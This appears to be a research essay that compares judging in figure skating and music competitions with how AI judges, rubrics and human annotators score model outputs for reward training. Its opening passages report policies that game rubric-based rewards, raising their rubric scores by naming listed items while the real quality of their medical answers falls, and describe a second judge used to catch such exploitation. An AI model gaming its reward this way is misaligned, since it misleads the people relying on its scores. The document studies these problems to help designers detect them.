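A second problem is that a careless AI judge gives credit too easily. In the medical training with a weaker judge, the share of newly earned criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. The weaker judge often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion or for only touching on the right topic. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Better checking therefore helps a lot with this problem, but it can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks.

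*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the damage to adding up the points. In the robot's rubric, a dance that misses the beat but includes all six decorative moves scores 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a dance that keeps time. The scoring of medical answers had the same weakness. Naming a listed item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After a model was trained on such rewards, its score for covering rubric items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, based on doctors' criteria kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

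The researchers then grouped the same criteria and gave a group points only if the answer met every criterion in it. Appropriateness after training was 34.9 with this grouping, compared with 26.0 without it. It was 36.7 when the AI judge scored the whole list at once. Both scores were still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so how the points are added up explains some of the decline but not most of it. Huang and colleagues use a stricter version, a veto, in which failing one essential criterion cancels the points for all the others. If missing the beat triggered a veto, the robot could not make up for it with decorations.

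Creative writing was an exception. The table shows the results of training models on summed points in four fields. The last two columns show how often two AI judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
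| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

The researchers don't know why writing improved. They suggest that a writing model may work the extra material into the text, whereas a medical model just appends it. The result is a good reason not to assume that the medical findings apply to the arts. But AI judges made every comparison, and in science the two judges disagreed almost completely, so a panel of writers might see less improvement.

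Designers can look for this kind of exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. But if both judges use the same incomplete rubric, they can agree while qualities missing from the rubric get worse, so some checks should use people or judges without the rubric.

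### How much taste fits into criteria

A rubric can't reward a quality that nobody listed, however its points are added up. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that rubrics suit creative work badly because they fix the relevant qualities in advance, while good work may succeed in a way no one anticipated. The qualities also depend on each other. For example, a character's psychology affects whether the plot makes sense. The researchers had tried a detailed rubric with many levels and abandoned it.

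*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* measures how much of people's preferences a list of written criteria leaves out. For stories on Reddit, a model that used written criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5 percent of the time. A model that also learned directly from the texts reached 79 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the criteria accounted for 16.5 of the second model's 29 points above chance, or 57 percent.

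Writing more criteria would barely have helped. Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised accuracy from 60.7 to 66.5 percent, and the researchers estimated that it would level off at 66.8. Some of the gap between the criteria and the model that read the texts may not reflect taste, because the model could also use cues unrelated to quality. They estimated that removing all such cues would reduce the model's accuracy to about 73 percent. If the criteria stayed as accurate as before, they would then account for 72 percent of the model's accuracy above chance.

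The two models also gave high scores to different stories. The one with criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the other favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The researchers did not train a policy on either model, but their comparison suggests which qualities a policy's writing might lack if its reward came only from a rubric.

On experts' best-of lists, the model based on criteria did as well as the one that learned from the texts. This is some evidence that criteria can capture expert taste, but expert selections tended to be the hardest to predict, so both models may have missed much of what the experts valued.

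High agreement on a total score can hide this problem. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), AI-written Korean essays scored 18.35 points higher than students' essays on a rubric, and two formal criteria accounted for 44.7 percent of the gap. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the readers' scores was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creativity and 0.23 for natural phrasing. A designer who checked only the total might miss that the readers agreed much less about these two qualities, which are among the most important in good writing.

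### Music juries that talk instead of adding points

Many classical music competitions have never formalised their judging to this extent. For *Judging by the Rules?*, Lom (2024) interviewed 33 skating insiders and 63 musicians. At one high-level organ competition, the judges argued over whether to reward technique or artistry, then agreed that the more artistic player should win. Other music competitions use elaborate scoring systems, but there is no common code.

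Lom attributes the difference largely to how the two fields are organised. One federation governs skating worldwide, and its competitions build on each other, so judges everywhere need the same rules, whereas each music competition can choose its own methods. The International Olympic Committee also put pressure on skating after the 2002 scandal. If this explanation is right, skating's detailed code may only reflect a greater need to look impartial, and is not evidence that skating is easier to measure than music.

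Discussion has a clear advantage over a rubric because a judge can raise a quality or fault that nobody thought to list. The one judge who noticed the robot lagging behind the music could tell the other eight. But discussion lets a confident judge sway the rest. Cheng and Gonzalez cite studies in which gymnastics and synchronised swimming judges moved towards their colleagues' marks once they knew them. And if a jury records only its joint decision, nobody can later check whether one member favoured a former pupil.

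The robot's designers could get most of the benefit by having judges separately mark a sample of dances, discuss the ones they disagree about, and mark them again. If the designers keep both sets of marks, they can see who changed their mind and in which direction. The judges can't discuss every dance the policy produces, but the designers can train a reward model on the judges' overall verdicts on the sample and use software to check every dance for falls and missed beats.

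## Selecting and monitoring judges

A record of which judge gave each mark helps the robot's designers, but it also helps anyone who has bribed or threatened a judge check whether the judge complied. In figure skating, the International Skating Union hid which judge gave each mark from 2002 to 2016. Since then, it has published enough information for anyone to match marks to judges' names.

### The case for secret marks and the case against

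Judges who make a deal need a way to check that each keeps to it. Suppose two judges agree to give each other's former pupils a 10. If marks are published with the judges' names, each can check what the other gave. If marks are anonymous, a judge can promise a 10, give an honest 7 and deny it, so the deal is worth less to both. Zitzewitz compares this to price-fixing, which is easier when each company can see what the others charge. The ISU defended anonymity as a way to make such deals harder to enforce and to shield judges from outside pressure.

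Hiding which judge gave which mark protects judges less well when the marks are still public. If two judges each promised a 10 and the score sheet shows only one 10, the judge who kept the promise knows the other broke it. In a group of four, if one 10 is missing, the judges who kept the promise know that someone broke it but not who.

Anonymity prevents outsiders from comparing a judge's marks for compatriots with the same judge's other marks. The US federation opposed it for this reason and kept publishing names at its national competitions. University departments have a similar debate about hiring votes. An open vote may restrain personal grudges, but it may also lead junior staff to copy the biases of senior colleagues.

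### Skating before and after anonymity

Zitzewitz compared three sets of competitions to see which effect was larger.

| Competitions | Events | Performances | Judges per performance | Compatriot effect, in standard deviations between skaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named judges, marks out of 6.0 (2000–02) | 16 | 2,976 | 8.4 | 0.043 |
| Anonymous judges, marks out of 6.0 (2002–04) | 23 | 3,678 | 11.1 | 0.052 |
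| Anonymous judges, points code (2003–09) | 107 | 15,159 | 10.2 | 0.051 |

His regression explains the panel's average score by the skater, the round, whether the event was in the skater's home country or region, and whether a compatriot was on the panel. The skater term accounts for the skater's usual quality and the round term for the panel's generosity, so the compatriot term measures how much better the same skater scores when a compatriot is judging. This method needs only the panel's average, so it works even when the judges are anonymous. But this estimate combines the compatriot's own bias with any favours from colleagues, and secrecy might increase the first while reducing the second.

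Under the old marks, the effect rose from 0.053 to 0.064 points after the ISU hid the judges' names, an increase of about 20 percent that was not statistically significant. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.043 and 0.035, so the data are compatible with anonymity eliminating the effect or more than tripling it. The study therefore gives no sign that anonymity reduced the effect and only weak evidence that it increased it.

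Other changes also complicate the comparison. Panels grew by almost three judges on average, which dilutes one judge's bias. Zitzewitz calculated that going from eight judges to eleven should have reduced the effect by about 6 percent. Judges on a large panel also gain less influence by being biased, and have more colleagues to stand out against. This suggests that the underlying bias grew by more than 20 percent. But the ISU began dropping marks at random in the same season, and judges may have behaved unusually after a scandal. The points code then changed what judges mark, so the third row of the table is even harder to compare with the first.

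The advantage of skating at home also grew, from about zero to 0.124 points. Host-country judges may have become more generous once nobody could identify them, but skaters may also have performed better at home in those seasons. The estimate of this increase is also imprecise.

The ISU had promised to monitor judges internally. Zitzewitz argues that outside monitors have an advantage because anyone can become one, so they compete to be right, whereas interested parties may capture a single internal monitor. He proposed publishing all the marks as a ready-made dataset, which would help analysts far more than colluding judges. Analysts need thousands of marks, while colluding judges need only a few, which they can find on any score sheet.

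### Sanctions and the falling premium

Once the ISU published judges' names again, outsiders started checking their scores. After the 2026 Olympics, Akabas found for the sports business outlet Sportico that 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes had favoured their own country's skaters, by an average of 1.93 points.

Liu and Shen estimate that the premium nevertheless fell by 44 percent on total scores, 50 percent on grades of execution and 51 percent on components between the 2016–17 and 2025–26 seasons. It fell in two steps, averaging 2.43 percent of the scale on total scores in the first two seasons, 1.92 percent in the next two, and 1.44 percent from 2021–22 onwards.

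Before the first drop, the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics. Its congress also told the Officials Assessment Commission, which checks judges' marks after each event, to report any sign of national bias. Around the second drop, the ISU suspended another judge for a year and had the commission start comparing each judge's total for a skater with that judge's totals for the two skaters placed just above and the two just below.

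The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that sanctions and screening deterred judges from favoring compatriots. Every judge came under the new rules at once, so there is no unscreened group to compare them with. The ISU also widened the scale for grades of execution before the 2018–19 season, replacing a range of −3 to +3 with one of −5 to +5. Liu and Shen express the premium as a share of the available range, and one grade is a sixth of the old range but only a tenth of the new one. A judge who went on giving compatriots the same number of extra grades would appear 40 percent less biased. The measured premium on grades fell by 36 percent that season, so the new scale could account for the entire fall. It can't explain the 25 percent fall in the premium on components, whose scale stayed the same.

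The second drop is better evidence of deterrence. The premium on total scores fell by about a third between 2019–20 and 2021–22, while the scale stayed the same. But the pandemic season, which has only two competitions in the data, fell between those seasons, and the judges who returned may have differed from those who left.

Judges may also have cut back only on the bias that the commission checks for. In second segments, Liu and Shen's estimate of the average premium fell from 1.75 percent in 2018–22 to 1.39 percent in 2022–26, while their estimate of the penalty on close rivals who skated before the compatriot was 0.22 percent in the first period and 0.23 percent in the second. The estimates can't rule out a moderate fall in the penalty, however. Liu and Shen recommend extending the screening to rivals.

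The effect of ending anonymity is also unclear. Without names from the years before 2016, nobody can compare individual judges' premiums before and after the change. Researchers could still use Zitzewitz's method to compare the combined advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, but Liu and Shen's data begin only when the names return. The premium stayed at about 2.4 percent for the first two seasons with names, though it may have dropped as soon as the names returned.

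The ISU has also sanctioned few of the judges who showed bias. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, concluded that both judges suspended in 2018 were undoubtedly biased, but were far from the only ones and not the worst. The ISU's commission considers whether there is an acceptable reason for an unusual mark, and a judge can be sanctioned if the commission rejects the reason or the judge repeats errors. The skating fan shanshani (2019), in *Comprehensive judge bias review*, argued that this procedure let judges escape scrutiny by being moderately biased at every event instead of extremely biased at one.

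The arithmetic supports that complaint. In earlier work, Zitzewitz estimated the typical bias at 0.45 standard deviations of the judges' marks for one performance. A judge with that bias who marks four compatriots at an event will be only 0.9 standard errors above the panel, which looks like chance. After 20 performances by compatriots, the same bias is 2 standard errors above the panel. A record kept across events can therefore reveal a bias that no single event would.

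### Who chooses the judges

A federation that wants medals has little reason to send its fairest judge. In the earlier comparison with ski jumping, skating federations tended to choose their more biased judges for the Olympics, while the central ski federation chose its less biased ones. That comparison covers only two sports, which differ in many other ways.

Skating's random draws decide only which federations supply a judge, and each of those federations still chooses the person it sends. At Grand Prix events, the host invites the judges.

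After the 2002 scandal, the ISU discussed choosing judges itself but apparently didn't. It is now moving in that direction. In July 2026 the ISU appointed Emilie Billow, a former member of its technical committee for singles and pairs, to a new post that covers training, evaluating and appointing figure skating officials.

A judge picked by a federation can distort the result for one skater, but a central body with a narrow view of good skating can affect every panel it selects. The robot's designers face the same choice. If each school of dance nominates a judge, the schools will probably send loyal ones, and if the designers pick all nine, they may pick people who share their own taste. The designers could let each school propose several candidates, then choose among them by how consistently they mark and how little they favour their own pupils.

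### The ranking of more than 500 judges

The ISU (2026) announced at its June congress that it will use a ranking of judges, based on their past marks, to appoint judges for the next world championships and later for other major events. To produce the ranking, it worked with a partner, Maelstrom, to analyse three seasons of marks from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges for accuracy, consistency and fairness.

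In *ISU Congress 2026*, cocteautwin (2026), a forum member who followed Maelstrom's presentation, noted that about 15 to 20 of the 51 Olympic judges had shown significant bias towards their own nation. If Maelstrom used the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would show such bias by chance alone. cocteautwin also mentioned a plan to add expert reviews, since the judge who disagrees with the panel is sometimes right.

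The ISU's announcements from the congress don't give the formula, the ranking or the weight of the expert reviews. In its summary of the congress, the ISU (2026) describes the work only as supporting "confidence, consistency and transparency in officiating". Without the formula, outsiders can't tell whether a judge ranks low for favouring compatriots or for having unusual taste. They also can't tell how the ranking treats judges with short records. If each of the 84 competitions had four panels of nine, there were about 3,000 seats, an average of six for each of 500 judges, and many judges will have had fewer.

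Liu and Shen used ten seasons of data to estimate each judge's premium for compatriots, and 60 judges had premiums significantly above zero after a correction for multiple testing. They refused to rank individual judges. Significance tests are more likely to single out judges from large federations who sit on many panels, because a long record makes even a modest bias detectable. Ranking judges by the size of their estimates can put someone who has marked only a few compatriots at the top or bottom by luck. Liu and Shen therefore warn readers not to use the estimates as evidence against particular people.

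A noisy ranking can still improve panels. Suppose judges' true premiums have a standard deviation of 1 percent of the scale, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. Choosing the half with the lowest estimates lowers the average premium by 0.56 percent of the scale, compared with 0.80 percent if the true values were known. But a quarter of the chosen judges will belong in the worse half, and a quarter of the rejected judges will belong in the better half. That error rate is tolerable for choosing a panel, since no judge has a right to a seat, but not for suspending a judge.

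### How scoring judges by agreement breeds conformity

The main danger of any such ranking is that it rewards judges for marking like everyone else, as FIG's marking score does. Skating fans call the result "corridor judging", where judges keep their marks within the range they expect from their colleagues. A contributor to the forum thread *Scoring bias at the national level* feared that judges would do this if honest differences led to accusations of bias.

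Suppose a judge thinks a dance deserves v and expects the other judges to give it p. The judge dislikes misstating their own view, at a cost of (mark − v)², and dislikes standing out, at a cost of w × (mark − p)². The mark with the lowest total cost is

(v + w × p) / (1 + w)

If w is 1, the judge moves her score halfway toward the score she expects from the others. The one judge who noticed the robot lagging behind the music wanted to give it a 4, but she gives it a 6 because she expects the others to give 8. This raises the panel's average from 7.56 to 7.78 and weakens the evidence of a fault.

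A shared expectation about how colleagues will mark does more harm. Imagine that all nine judges think a dance deserves 8, but each expects the others to give 6 because its school has a poor reputation, so each compromises and gives it 7. The judges then agree on a mark that none of them thinks is right, and a ranking based on agreement would score them all highly. Conformity would also hold back a robot that invents a new kind of dance, if judges expect their colleagues to dislike it.

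It is less certain that real judges conform this much. If publishing names had pushed skating judges' marks towards the panel's, hiding the names in 2002 should have spread the marks out. In Zitzewitz's data, the standard deviation of the judges' marks for one performance barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.21 for technical merit and from 0.19 to 0.20 for artistic impression. This is some evidence that public exposure alone does not make judges conform much. It is weaker evidence about official scoring, because the ISU still monitored judges while they were anonymous to the public. A ranking that decides which judges go to the world championships also gives them a much stronger motive to conform than public exposure does.

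Selection can narrow the range of tastes on a panel even if no judge changes a mark. Ranking judges by their distance from the median and dropping the furthest removes those with minority tastes. The median then moves towards the majority, so the remaining dissenters look more extreme in the next ranking.

The designers can avoid much of this by scoring judges on tests that don't depend on the majority, such as repeated recordings, planted faults and hidden names. When a mark is far from the others, they can have the performance reviewed before drawing conclusions about the judge. Mercier and Heiniger similarly used outlier detection in gymnastics to find misjudged gymnasts.

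### Agreement checks on annotators

Companies that collect preference data often check annotators by how often they agree with the others, and this can remove minority tastes in the same way. Suppose most annotators share one taste and match the majority's verdict on 85 percent of pairs. A careful minority shares that taste on half of the pairs and has the opposite taste on the other half. They will match the majority on 85 percent of the first half and 15 percent of the second, or 50 percent overall, the same score as someone who clicks at random. A company that drops everyone below 70 percent will remove both the careful minority and the random clickers, but keep a somewhat careless member of the majority who scores 75 percent.

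Agreement checks also miss any error that the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may shift what annotators prefer. Suppose rested annotators are evenly split between a soothing answer and a blunt one, but exhausted annotators choose the soothing one 70 percent of the time. If 60 percent of the judgments come from exhausted annotators, the soothing answer wins 62 percent of comparisons, and a pooled reward model scores it 0.49 higher. Adding annotators who work under the same conditions would not change this. Two exhausted annotators would also agree on 58 percent of such pairs, compared with 50 percent for two rested ones, so an agreement check would favour the exhausted annotators.

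Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis to test. Most public evidence of strain is about people who label harmful content, and much less is about people who rank chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs, which is one way the strain could carry over.

### What a preference dataset should record

Most of the checks in judged sport are possible only because someone kept the right records. A reward dataset needs at least the following.

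| Record | What designers can estimate with it |
|---|---|
| A stable code for each judge | Severity, taste and each judge's own bias |
| Ties to the people or models being judged | The bonus for a tie |
| Time, order and position on the screen | Drift, order effects and a habit of choosing one side |
| Repeated items | Inconsistency |
| Which items each judge could have received | Whether strict judges happened to get one kind of work |
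| Workload and breaks | Effects of fatigue |
| Judges removed, with their data and the reason | Whose taste the cleaning took out |

Designers have to collect some of this information before the judging starts. For example, a list of a judge's former pupils is easy to make then but hard to reconstruct afterwards. Having judges mark some dances twice takes less effort. If each judge marks 20 dances twice, the standard error of that judge's estimated inconsistency is about 16 percent of its size.

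Existing datasets often don't include everything on this list. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often a timestamp, but don't reliably include codes for individual annotators. They usually omit time on task, breaks, workload and what a person had seen earlier, and in many cases they also omit the logs of who received which task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give no count of datasets, but these gaps mean that outsiders often can't apply even a simple correction for severity. The comparison of repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms was possible only because those datasets show which ratings came from the same person.

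Publishing marks under codes instead of names lets outsiders look for bias without telling a judge's colleagues who gave which mark. Judges can still make deals, though. A judge could agree to give an obscure recording an odd mark, such as 3.7, and a partner who found that mark in the published data would know the judge's code. The designers can weaken such deals by releasing the data only after the judging has ended, when the partner can no longer use their own marks to retaliate if the judge breaks the deal.
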